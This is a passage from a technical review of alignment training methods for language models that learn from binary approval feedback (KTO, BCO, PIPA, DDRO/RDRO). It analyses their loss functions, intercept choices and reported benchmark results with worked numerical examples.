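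Another test kept just one answer per prompt. On UltraFeedback, this halved the data and barely changed the six-benchmark average, which went from 39.9 to 39.7. On OpenAssistant, it removed 72% of the data used to train Mistral-7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so the lead over DPO is suggestive at best. KTO evidently doesn't need both answers to a prompt. But each label still came from a comparison, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down were equally likely at every prompt. A log of real thumbs would not guarantee that balance.

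The ablation most relevant to the optimality reading replaced $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, which turns KTO into maximum likelihood for the labels. Scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, and the average dropped to 36.4, close to DPO's 36.1. Noisy labels may be one reason, since the original loss gives little weight to examples that strongly contradict the model, while the likelihood version gives them the most. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found a similar gap in small classification tasks. In their noisiest setting, 65% of the examples labelled positive were truly positive, as were 45% of those labelled negative. The sigmoid loss reached a balanced accuracy of 81–95% on four datasets, against 73–81% for the logistic loss. With clean labels, the losses performed about equally well.

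*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reports that KTO did worse than methods with a log-sigmoid loss. It suggests that updates on early examples can lower the probability of approved answers that come up later in the same pass. KTO would then push those answers up only weakly, while a log-sigmoid loss would still push them up at full strength. How KTO compares with DPO also varies by model. When Wang, Li and Liu trained on split pairs of mathematics solutions, KTO beat DPO on GSM8K by 76.7 to 68.4 with a DeepSeek model but lost by 62.5 to 67.2 with a Qwen model.

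The 2024 ablation also changed the logarithm without changing the intercept. A wrong $z_0$ does limited harm in standard KTO, but in the likelihood version $-\beta z_0$ is the model's estimate of the intercept, and it cannot be positive. For split pairs in the running example, the correct intercept at $\beta = 1$ is 0.40. The likelihood version therefore had a disadvantage unrelated to the logarithm, and its poor scores are weak evidence of how a classifier with a better intercept would perform.

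## BCO: a classifier with one shift for all prompts

KTO's scores fell when its developers put the logarithm back, but that version kept a reference point that can't go below zero. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the logarithm with a different reference point. Jung and colleagues posted a preprint on BCO in April 2024, and the ACL conference published a revised version in July 2025.

BCO is logistic regression on approval labels, with the scaled log-ratio as the score. Write $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta h_\theta(x,y)$. The loss is

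$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{O=1}\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y) - \delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{O=0}\big[\log\sigma(\delta - r_\theta(x,y))\big].$$

The number $\delta$, which Jung and colleagues call the reward shift, is the same for every prompt. The classifier's log-odds of approval are $r_\theta - \delta$, so $-\delta$ is its intercept. At a single prompt with the right $\delta$, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the labels, so the odds-tilted policy is the target.

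The loss averages approved and disapproved answers separately, so the two groups count equally whatever their sizes. In the running example, raters approve 62% of answers, so this subtracts log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, from the intercept. The intercept falls from 1.57 to 1.08, so the correct $\delta$ is −1.08, a value that KTO's reference point can never take.

Because of the logarithm, BCO also keeps adjusting the model on answers whose labels strongly contradict it, including mislabelled ones, while KTO's adjustments shrink. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equally.

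### An upper bound on DPO's loss

Jung and colleagues justify the classifier by showing that its loss is always larger than DPO's. Take an approved answer and a disapproved answer to the same prompt, with scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, and let $u = e^{-(r_w-\delta)}$ and $v = e^{r_l-\delta}$. Since $\delta$ cancels in the product $uv$, the two losses are

$$\underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)}_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1+uv), \qquad \underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-r_l)}_{\text{classifier}} = \log(1+u+v+uv).$$

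Both $u$ and $v$ are positive, so the classifier's loss is larger. Averaging over pairs preserves the inequality, which completes the proof.

If training brings the classifier's loss close to zero, DPO's loss must therefore be close to zero too. But the bound holds for every $\delta$, including absurd values, so it doesn't justify any particular shift. Reducing the classifier's loss also doesn't guarantee a lower DPO loss. With $\delta = 0$, moving the two scores from −2 and −4 to 1 and 0 cuts the classifier's loss from 2.15 to 1.01, but raises DPO's loss from 0.13 to 0.31. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound does not always minimise the original objective.

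The gap matters most when raters disagree, because neither loss can reach zero. Suppose a dataset compares only answers A and B, A wins 90% of the time, and each comparison is split into a thumbs-up for the winner and a thumbs-down for the loser. DPO's best fit separates the two scores by 2.20. The classifier's best fit gives A a 90% chance of approval and B a 10% chance, which separates the scores by 4.39. At that separation, DPO's loss is 0.45, above its minimum of 0.33.

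A tighter bound does not remove this error. For a single pair, the bound is tightest when $\delta$ lies midway between the two scores, and the classifier's loss is then

$$2\log\big(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)/2}\big).$$

This is twice the DPO loss with $\beta$ halved, so its best fit has double the separation. The same doubling occurs when a matched study estimates a separate intercept for every pair.

The doubling disappears with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Raters who judge A and B separately approve A 90% of the time and B 50% of the time, and the classifier with the correct intercept separates the two by 2.20. So for such data, maximum likelihood is a better justification for BCO than BCO's connection to DPO.

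A stronger kind of guarantee uses regret, the difference between a loss and the lowest value it could reach. Agarwal (2012) proves in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* that a small regret on the ordinary logistic loss, which uses individually labeled examples, implies a small regret in ranking. The ranking error is the chance that a randomly drawn negative example scores above a randomly drawn positive one. This guarantee covers noisy labels because it does not require the loss itself to approach zero.

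For thumbs data, however, Agarwal's two examples would usually come from different prompts. A scoring function can rank many such pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions. DPO's loss, by contrast, compares only answers to the same prompt.

### The shift as an estimate of the intercept

Jung and colleagues choose $\delta$ to make the bound tight. Since $uv$ does not depend on $\delta$, the sum $u+v$ is smallest when $u = v$, which puts $\delta$ at $(r_w+r_l)/2$. Thumbs data have no pairs, so they replace the two scores with group averages:

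$$\delta = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O=1}[r_\theta(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{O=0}[r_\theta(x,y)]\Big).$$

This argument doesn't involve the intercept, but the rule can approximate it. The rule is exact if the scores of approved and disapproved answers follow normal distributions with equal variance and the two groups have equal weight. The curves then cross at the midpoint of their averages, which is where an answer has even odds of approval.

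In the running example, the log-ratios under the odds-tilted policy are 0.62 for A, −1.57 for B and −3.77 for C. Approved answers are mostly A and have an average log-ratio of −0.05. Disapproved answers are mostly B and C and average −2.32. The midpoint of these averages is −1.19, below the correct value of −1.08, because C's very low log-ratio pulls it down.

An error of 0.10 is small at $\beta = 1$. If $\delta$ stayed at −1.19, the probabilities that match the labels would be 10% too low. The rule makes the same error at $\beta = 0.1$, but the matching probabilities would then be about 64% too low.

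In practice, Jung and colleagues update $\delta$ during training as a moving average. If the scores of all labelled answers fall by the same amount, both group averages and $\delta$ fall by that amount too, so the differences $r_\theta - \delta$ and the loss do not change. BCO can therefore leave the overall level of these scores as undetermined as DPO does, unless the labelled answers already cover nearly all of the model's probability.

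This weakens a common reason for using BCO. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines BCO with DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers. The paper reports that models trained on large preference datasets with DPO alone could produce repetitive answers and poor reasoning, so BCO was added to teach the absolute quality of each answer. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.0% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, 8.7 points above the starting model. *CoRe* (2026) uses the same mixture to train a model that rewrites video-search queries. It credits the BCO term with "absolute calibration", which should stop DPO from lowering preferred and rejected answers together. A shift that follows the average score cannot prevent this, except briefly while the moving average lags behind. The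 fine-tuning term opposes the fall directly, because it rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer.

How a program computes the average also matters. An older edition of Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for BCO in the TRL library, describes $\delta$ as the moving average of all rewards. This equals the midpoint of the two group averages only if the two kinds of label are equally common. In the running example, the pooled average is −0.91. If users who dislike an answer are three times as likely to press a button, it falls to −1.52. The correct $\delta$ for logistic regression on the unweighted labels instead rises from −1.57 to −0.47, because thumbs-up have become rarer. The midpoint of the group averages stays at −1.19, and the correct value for the loss with equal weights stays at −1.08. Computing $\delta$ from the group averages is therefore much safer.

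*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* tested this choice on a related problem. It treats a user's own writing as approved and other people's writing as disapproved, and corrects for what the two have in common. It keeps a separate moving average for each group. A version with a joint average did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the user's text when there was little of that text and 1.5 disapproved examples for every approved one. Separate averages made training much less sensitive to this ratio.

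### Matching the prompts

Approved and disapproved answers can come from very different prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be for writing and most thumbs-down will be for code. The classifier's loss then no longer bounds a DPO loss, because the approved and disapproved answers cannot be paired by prompt. Training may also lower the probability of coding answers in general instead of separating good code from bad.

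The preprint by Jung and colleagues corrects for this by reweighting the disapproved answers so that their prompts have the same distribution as those of the approved answers. By Bayes' rule, the required weight is

$$\frac{p(x \mid O=1)}{p(x \mid O=0)} = \frac{P(O=1 \mid x)}{P(O=0 \mid x)} \times \frac{P(O=0)}{P(O=1)}.$$

All these probabilities refer to the labelled data. The preprint assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equally common overall, so it keeps only the first factor, the odds of approval at the prompt. If 80% of all labels are thumbs-up, the omitted second factor is one quarter. With separate averages for the two groups, each disapproved answer would then count four times as much as each approved one at every prompt. A loss that adds up individual labels would not need the second factor.

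The correct weights balance the approved and disapproved labels for every prompt. The running example has 620 approved answers and 380 disapproved ones, so the odds of approval are about 1.63. Weighting each disapproved answer by these odds brings their total weight to 620, equal to the number of approved answers.

The same formula gives very little weight to each disapproval when the model almost always fails on a prompt. If raters approve 2 of 100 answers, each disapproval has a weight of about 0.02, so the 98 disapprovals together count as much as the two approvals, and the prompt's total weight is 4. If raters approve 95 of 100 answers, each disapproval has a weight of 19, and the total is 190. If raters reject every answer, the prompt has no weight.

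This makes some sense, since we can't tell from rejections alone which answer would have been acceptable. But the prompts where users are unhappiest, which developers may care about most, have the least influence on training.

A log with one label per prompt is not enough to calculate the odds of approval at each prompt, so a second model has to estimate them from similar prompts. The current edition of Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* offers this as an option. It converts prompts into numerical vectors and trains a classifier on a sample of them, 1,024 by default, to estimate the odds. By default it also keeps the odds between 0.5 and 10. The lower limit applies when the estimated approval rate is below one third, and the upper limit when it is above 91%. At the prompt with 98 rejections and two approvals, the lower limit makes the rejections count as 49 examples, so they still influence training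 but no longer balance the approvals.

### Two prompts with one shift

Balancing the labels at each prompt does not give every prompt the same intercept. Suppose a second, harder prompt also has three possible answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the odds of approval are one ninth as high as at the first prompt. Raters then approve the three answers 50%, 10% and about 1% of the time. The ratios between the odds are unchanged, so the odds-tilted policy is still 0.93, 0.06 and 0.005.

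| With $\beta = 1$ | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 62% | 28% |
| Weight on each disapproval | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| Correct $\delta$ without balancing | −1.57 | 0.62 |
| Correct $\delta$ after balancing | −1.08 | −0.31 |
| Midpoint rule at the odds-tilted policy | −1.19 | −0.53 |

Balancing reduces the difference between the correct shifts by about two thirds, from 2.20 to 0.78. The rest remains because the correct intercept depends on the average odds of approval, while balancing removes only the odds of the average approval probability. These two quantities differ when approval is common.

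With 1,000 labels from each prompt, the midpoint rule gives a shared $\delta$ of −0.83, which is too high for the first prompt and too low for the second. The probabilities that would match the balanced labels add up to 1.29 at the first prompt, which is impossible, and to 0.60 at the second. In a real model, unlabelled answers could take the missing 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the sum at the second prompt is below 0.01. Training would stop long before reaching that point, but it would still lower the probability of reasonable answers to the hard question.

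Tuning $\delta$ cannot fix this, because any value that suits one prompt is wrong for the other. *PIPA* instead lets the term vary with the prompt and learns it along with the model.

### The experiments

In the preprint, Jung and colleagues tested the reweighting on UltraFeedback. They counted a score of 5 as a thumbs-up, which also determined how common approval was. They varied the share of prompts that had both approved and disapproved answers. When this share is low, the prompts with approved answers differ more from the prompts with disapproved answers, so the reweighting has more to correct.

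In the preprint's ablation, the shift and the reweighting together raised the win rate by about four points, from 12.18% for the plain classifier to 16.16% for the complete method. Partial versions reached 13.75% and 14.84%. The evidence is thin, though, and the preprint reports one of its gains inconsistently, since the text gives a rise from 21.59% to 25.09% but the table shows 14.60% to 16.16%. The ACL version leaves out both the reweighting and these experiments, so its results concern only the classifier and the shift.

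For that version, Jung and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets of paired comparisons, UltraFeedback and Capybara, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. The plain classifier with $\delta = 0$ always beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than DPO. With the shift, the classifier performed about as well as DPO in most cases. It occasionally did better, but not by a statistically significant margin. KTO generally fell between fine-tuning and DPO.

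The shift also affected how far the models moved from the reference model. BCO and DPO ended at a similar KL divergence from it, while KTO and the plain classifier stayed closer. KTO's reference point fell to zero early in training and remained there. The plain classifier's smaller movement agrees with the running example, where leaving out the intercept gives A too little probability. It also complicates the comparison, because all methods used the same $\beta$ and the plain classifier might have caught up with a smaller $\beta$. On Capybara, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with BCO wrote 417 tokens per answer on average, against 324 for the plain classifier. Jung and colleagues note that answer length rose roughly in proportion to measured performance, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers.

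HelpSteer2, a dataset based mostly on real users' prompts, provided labels that did not come from comparisons. It has two answers per prompt, each with a helpfulness score. The researchers counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. In GPT-4o's judgments, BCO beat DPO for all four models, while KTO beat DPO only for the small ones. The researchers also trained two larger instruction-tuned models on this dataset and tested them on standard chat benchmarks.

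| Training method | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO had the highest Arena-Hard scores, but the margins of error are about two points. These four methods gave answers of similar length there, so length is unlikely to explain BCO's lead. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, BCO helped Llama and slightly hurt Qwen.

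Another problem with the comparison is how KTO was weighted. Only 39% of the HelpSteer2 labels were thumbs-up. For BCO, the researchers repeated approved examples to balance the groups. For KTO, they report setting $\lambda_U$, the weight on disapproved answers, to 1.58, although disapproved answers were already more common. That would put KTO's break-even probability at 61%, far above the dataset's approval rate. The reported setting may be a notation error, but if it is accurate, KTO ran with nearly the opposite of its recommended weights.

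HelpSteer2 is also a weak test of whether one shift can serve prompts with very different approval rates. Jung and colleagues dropped pairs with equal scores, so no prompt could have two thumbs-up. The published counts imply that about 77% of prompts had one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, and the rest had two thumbs-down. Real logs would contain many questions that the model nearly always answers well, but any such question in these data has at least one thumbs-down. Jung and colleagues list the lack of a benchmark with real binary labels as the main limitation of their work.

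## PIPA: learning the approval rate of each prompt

BCO applies the same shift to easy and hard prompts. PIPA (prior-informed preference alignment) uses a neural network to compute a separate value for each prompt, which Wang, Li and Liu interpret as the prompt's approval rate in their ICML 2025 paper. They treat training as statistical estimation of the conditioned policy, $p(y \mid x, O=1)$, from a set of labelled answers and some prior knowledge about where the answers came from.

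### Why disapproved answers need a prior

The labelled answers at a prompt depend on the approval rate, the distribution of approved answers and the distribution of disapproved answers. If these can vary independently, a thumbs-down affects only the estimates of the approval rate and the disapproved distribution. In the running example, the 380 disapproved answers could all be A or all be C, and the best estimate of the conditioned policy would still be the proportions among the 620 approved answers. Maximum likelihood then amounts to fine-tuning on approved answers.

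Maximum likelihood is already the statistically optimal way to use the approved answers, so Wang, Li and Liu ask how disapproved answers could improve on it. Disapproved answers can help only if prior knowledge links the two groups. For example, if we know that A makes up half of all answers, then the more often A appears among the disapproved answers, the less often it can appear among the approved ones. PMPO relies on the same link when it subtracts disapproved answers from the reference model's output.

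### Two assumptions about the reference model

PIPA has two versions, which differ in what the reference model represents. In both, the trained model $\pi_\theta$ represents the approved answers, and a learned function $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, represents the approval rate.

PIPA-M (for "marginal") takes the reference model to be the mixture of approved and disapproved answers:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = g(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + (1-g(x))\,p(y \mid x, O=0).$$

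PIPA-N (for "negative") takes the reference model to be the disapproved answers alone, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, O=0)$. Bayes' rule turns each assumption into a predicted approval probability $q$. With $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio, as before,

$$q_{\text{M}} = g(x)\,e^{h_\theta(x,y)}, \qquad q_{\text{N}} = \sigma\Big(h_\theta(x,y) + \log\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\Big).$$

Both versions then minimise the ordinary classification loss,

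$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,O\log q + (1-O)\log(1-q)\,\big].$$

PIPA-M therefore uses Levine's exponential link, and PIPA-N uses the logistic link. PIPA-N is close to BCO with $\beta = 1$ and the log-odds of $g(x)$ in place of the fixed intercept. One shift could not fit both of the earlier prompts, but PIPA-N can learn a $g$ of 0.83 for the easier prompt and 0.35 for the harder one, and it reaches the odds-tilted policy at both.

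Under PIPA-N, a thumbs-down pushes the language model away from the answer with strength $q$, which never exceeds 1. Under PIPA-M, the strength is $q/(1-q)$, which is 0.11 when the predicted chance of approval is 10% and 9 when it is 90%. A thumbs-up under PIPA-M has the same effect on the language model as ordinary fine-tuning, whatever the value of $g$.

PIPA-M's networks can produce values of $q$ above 1. Wang, Li and Liu report that this is rare in practice, and they clip $q$ just below 1. An ordinary clip has zero gradient beyond its limit, so a disapproved answer whose predicted probability of approval, $q$, exceeded that limit would contribute no gradient to training.

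In practice, PIPA applies the loss to every token, and $g$ becomes the chance that an answer with a given beginning gets approval. Suppose the first word of A commits the model to A. The chance of approval rises from 62% to 90% at that word, so PIPA-M should make the word 90/62, or 1.45, times as likely. This raises the word's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, which is A's probability under the conditioned policy. In a longer answer, the intermediate values of $g$ cancel, so PIPA-M has the same target whether it works with tokens or whole answers. For PIPA-N the two targets differ slightly. If B and C begin with the same word, the token version gives A a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.93.

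### Which assumption fits the labels

Thumbs data usually consist of labels on a model's own answers. If that model is the reference model and every answer gets a label, the reference model's distribution is by definition the mixture of approved and disapproved answers, as PIPA-M assumes. PIPA-N assumes that the reference model produces only disapproved answers, so the approved ones would have to come from somewhere else, such as human writers.

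The table shows what each version learns in the running example, depending on which answers the reference model reproduces. In every row, raters approve A 90% of the time, B 50% and C 10%, and all three have plenty of labels.

| Reference model reproduces | Reference (A, B, C) | PIPA-M learns | PIPA-M's $g$ | PIPA-N learns | PIPA-N's $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.005 | 0.83 |
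| Disapproved answers | 0.13, 0.39, 0.47 | 0.33, 0.54, 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Approved answers | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.16, 0.004 | 0.78 | 0.96, 0.04, 0.001 | 0.87 |

Each version recovers the conditioned policy and the true approval rate of 62% when its assumption holds. When the reference model produces all the answers, PIPA-N's $g$ is 0.83, which is the average odds of approval, 4.82, converted into a probability. Here $g$ is never below the true rate, because the average odds are at least as high as the odds at the average approval rate, but it is close to the true rate when approval is rare.

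A $g$ of 0.83 implies that 86% of the labelled answers are A, when only half of them are. The loss does not penalise this error because it covers only the label given the answer, and not how often each answer occurs. Including that frequency in the loss would make no difference to PIPA-M, whose prior already fixes it, but would change PIPA-N a great deal. If PIPA-N maximised the joint probability of answers and labels, each disapproved answer would contribute $(1-g)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which does not contain the trained model. Disapproved answers would again have no effect on the policy, and the result would be fine-tuning on approved answers, with $g$ at 0.62. The link that Wang, Li and Liu describe between approved and disapproved answers therefore comes from the choice of loss, not from PIPA-N's prior by itself.

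The policy can still be good when $g$ is wrong. The odds-tilted policy is a sensible target, and PIPA-N reaches it even if developers filter the data by label, because the filtering changes only the learned $g$. PIPA-M is less robust to selection by label. If users who dislike an answer are three times as likely to press a button, the log no longer has the reference model's proportions, and PIPA-M learns probabilities of 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02 instead of 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03.

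### DPO and KTO as choices of prior

Wang, Li and Liu argue that DPO and KTO make the same assumption about the reference model as PIPA-N but differ in what they assume about the approval rate.

For DPO, imagine drawing one approved and one disapproved answer to a prompt and shuffling them. If disapproved answers follow the reference model, the probability that $y_1$ is the approved one is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)} = \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)\big).$$

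Taking the logarithm gives DPO's objective with $\beta = 1$. DPO is compatible with any approval rate, although Wang, Li and Liu say it assumes a rate of one half. Their proof uses the one half only for the shuffle, in which either order is equally likely. If the true approval rate were 62%, both orders would have the same factor of 0.62 × 0.38, which cancels.

DPO also needs a weaker assumption about the reference model, because any constant factor in the ratio of approved to disapproved answers cancels too. In the running example, A is 5.5 times as common among approved answers as among disapproved ones, B is 0.61 times as common, and C is 0.07 times as common. Each of these ratios is 2.96 times the corresponding ratio of the odds-tilted policy to the reference model, so DPO finds that policy even though the reference model is not the disapproved class. Other work also supports viewing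 DPO as estimating a ratio of two distributions. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, cites a 2025 result that DPO corresponds to doing this by logistic regression.

For KTO, the approval rate does matter. If the reference model is the disapproved class, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(O=1 \mid x,y) = \sigma\Big(h_\theta(x,y) - \log\frac{P(O=0 \mid x)}{P(O=1 \mid x)}\Big).$$

This matches KTO's $\sigma(h_\theta - z_0)$ if the log prior odds of disapproval equal $z_0$, which is a KL divergence.

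A KL divergence is never negative, so on this reading no prompt has an approval rate above 50%. The rate starts at 50%, when the two models are identical, and falls as training moves them apart. At the odds-tilted policy in the running example, where the divergence is 0.47, the implied rate is 38%. At a divergence of 10, it is about 1 in 22,000. But the labels are already in the log, so their approval rate can't depend on how far training has gone. In standard KTO this error does limited damage because, as shown earlier, $z_0$ doesn't affect which answers get pushed up.

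Both proofs set $\beta = 1$, although Wang, Li and Liu ran DPO and KTO with $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the approved answers follow a blend of the reference model and the trained model, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}\pi_\theta^{\beta}$, rather than the trained model alone. KTO's ceiling of one half still holds.

Wang, Li and Liu find KTO's assumption about each prompt's approval rate unnatural. PIPA-N learns the rate instead and restores the logarithm, so it tests the likelihood approach more fairly than KTO's own ablation does.

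### Learning the rate from few labels

In PIPA, $g$ is a small extra output on the language model that adds fewer than 1% more parameters. One label can't determine a prompt's intercept, but similar prompts produce similar internal states, so the network can estimate a prompt's approval rate from labels on other prompts.

Some ambiguity remains if raters never see certain answers. Suppose A and B have many labels but C has none. PIPA-M must match $g\,\pi_\theta(\text{A}) = 0.45$ and $g\,\pi_\theta(\text{B}) = 0.15$. The approval rate $g$ then lies between 60%, if raters would always reject C, and 80%, if they would always approve it, and C's probability is at most 0.25. PIPA-N allows any $g$ from 0.83 up to 1, and as $g$ approaches 1, C can take almost all the probability. PIPA-M's assumption is thus more informative about unlabelled answers, but only if training enforces its limits on them,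 and clipping enforces those limits only on labelled answers.

The network may also memorise the labels if each prompt has only one and training makes many passes over the data. In that case $g$ could act as a free intercept for each prompt, and PIPA-N would then stop learning about answers. PIPA-M would turn into fine-tuning on approved answers, because a thumbs-up has the same effect at any $g$, while the effect of a thumbs-down would vanish as $g$ approached 0. Wang, Li and Liu trained for only one pass, on data with several solutions per problem, so their experiments did not test this.

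Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed learning a separate term for each prompt in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Their method, DRO-V, minimises the squared error $(r - V(x) - \beta h_\theta(x,y))^2$, where $r$ is the rating and a network learns the prompt term $V(x)$. They prove that the correct policy and $V$ are the only exact solution if the data include every answer the reference model could give. The case of A and B without C shows why they need that condition. When thumbs are ratings of 0 and 1, squared error makes the approval probability the reward, so the method learns neither the conditioned nor the odds-tilted policy.

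Their experiments give direct evidence for varying the term. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on UltraFeedback and had PaLM 2 compare its answers with those of the starting model. The trained model won 76.6% of comparisons with separate values of $V$ and 72.1% with a single value for each batch. DRO-V also won 63.4% of direct comparisons with KTO, and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model. But DRO-V learned from the full numerical ratings, while KTO had only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether each rating exceeded the batch average.

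Their win rate fell to between 55% and 58% when a single network supplied both the policy and $V$, which is less encouraging for PIPA's design. That network took $V$ from the outputs that predict the next token, whereas PIPA gives $g$ its own two-layer output, which may avoid the conflict between the two tasks.

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) calculates the prompt-level term from several answers to the same prompt instead of learning it. It computes $Z(x)$ by summing $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ over the rated answers only, which treats them as the only possible answers, so their target probabilities add up to 1. With a single rated answer, the rating cancels and the target probability is 1 whether the rater liked the answer or not. In the paper's tests on UltraFeedback, keeping only a quarter of the answers per prompt cut a Mistral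 model's win rate against ordinary fine-tuning from 88.6% to 85.1%. This was worse than dropping the prompt-level term altogether, which gave a win rate of 86.7%.

### The mathematics experiments

Wang, Li and Liu tested PIPA on AlphaMath, a set of machine-written solutions to training problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each solution is labelled correct or incorrect, and its steps have scores from a tree search. They first fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, on the correct solutions, then trained the fine-tuned models for one pass with each method. The paired data match each correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, while the full data also include the unmatched incorrect solutions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for training on whole-solution labels, the setting closest to thumbs feedback. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss.

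| Data | Method | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | DPO | 68.4 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Paired | IPO | 69.1 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Paired | KTO | 76.7 | 62.5 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| Paired | PIPA-M | 79.1 | 73.8 | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| Paired | PIPA-N | 80.3 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 47.3 |
| Full | KTO | 76.0 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| Full | PIPA-M | 79.1 | 74.8 | 51.0 | 52.8 |
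| Full | PIPA-N | 81.0 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 52.0 |

PIPA-M beat every older method in every column. PIPA-N did best with DeepSeek but fell behind IPO with Qwen on the paired data. Labels on individual steps helped somewhat on MATH but not consistently on GSM8K.

These gains are not clear evidence that learning each prompt's approval rate helps. In the paired data, every problem has as many correct solutions as incorrect ones, so the rate is always one half and there is nothing to learn. But PIPA leads KTO by about as much there as on the full data. Unlike KTO, PIPA also uses the logarithm, applies its loss to each token and has no $\beta$, and any of these differences could explain the lead.

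An ablation isolates the effect of $g$ better. Fixing $g$ at 0.5 lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 78.2% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 51.8% to 47.9% on MATH. This is good evidence against using 0.5, but most solutions in the full data are incorrect, so 0.5 was too high, and a lower constant might have closed part of the gap. The learned $g$ also varies from token to token within a solution, and this may matter more than its variation between prompts. Wang, Li and Liu show that $g$ predicts the labels better than chance after 300 training steps, but they don't compare it with the measured share of correct solutions to each problem.

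The experiments also satisfied neither assumption about the reference model. To save computation, Wang, Li and Liu used the model they had fine-tuned on correct solutions, which is closest to the last row of the earlier table. They then tried references that fit the theory better, training further on all solutions for PIPA-M and on incorrect ones for PIPA-N. Accuracy fell slightly in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. They suspect that a few passes of fine-tuning were not enough to make these references accurate. The running example suggests another explanation. Accurate references lead to the conditioned policy, which gives A 73%, whereas a reference made of approved answers leads to 84% or 96%. On a mathematics test, where only correct answers count, a model trained with the less accurate reference should score higher.

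Correctness is also an easier label than approval. A finished solution is right or wrong whoever reads it, so no solution corresponds to answer B, which half of raters like. The label also involves no cut-off and no users who press a button only when annoyed. The share of correct solutions to a problem depends on the problem and the model, whereas an approval rate also depends on who did the rating, and $g(x)$ takes only the prompt as input. Wang, Li and Liu leave tasks other than mathematics to future work, and it appears that no one has yet tested PIPA on thumbs from real users.

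## DDRO and RDRO: one approval rate for every prompt

PIPA-M treats the reference model as a mixture of approved and disapproved answers and learns the proportions for each prompt. DDRO and RDRO keep the mixture but use one approval rate for every prompt. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) introduced DDRO in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) introduced RDRO in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* to make DDRO's training stable. Both methods aim at the conditioned policy, and both come with a proof that training reaches it given enough data, without assuming a particular model of people's preferences.

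### Estimating a ratio from two samples

Let $p^+(y \mid x)$ be the conditioned policy and $p^-(y \mid x)$ the distribution of disapproved answers. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback gives a sample from each. Density-ratio estimation uses two such samples to estimate how many times more likely an item is under one distribution than under the other. The ratio can be estimated directly, without first estimating each distribution. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) point out in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* that estimating the distributions separately and dividing works poorly without a good parametric model, because estimating a whole distribution is hard.

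A classifier can estimate the ratio if it is trained on an equal mix of the two samples to tell which sample each item came from. Its odds that an item came from the approved sample are the estimate. In the running example, A is 5.5 times as common in the approved sample as in the other, so the odds that an A from the mix is an approved answer are 5.5 to 1.

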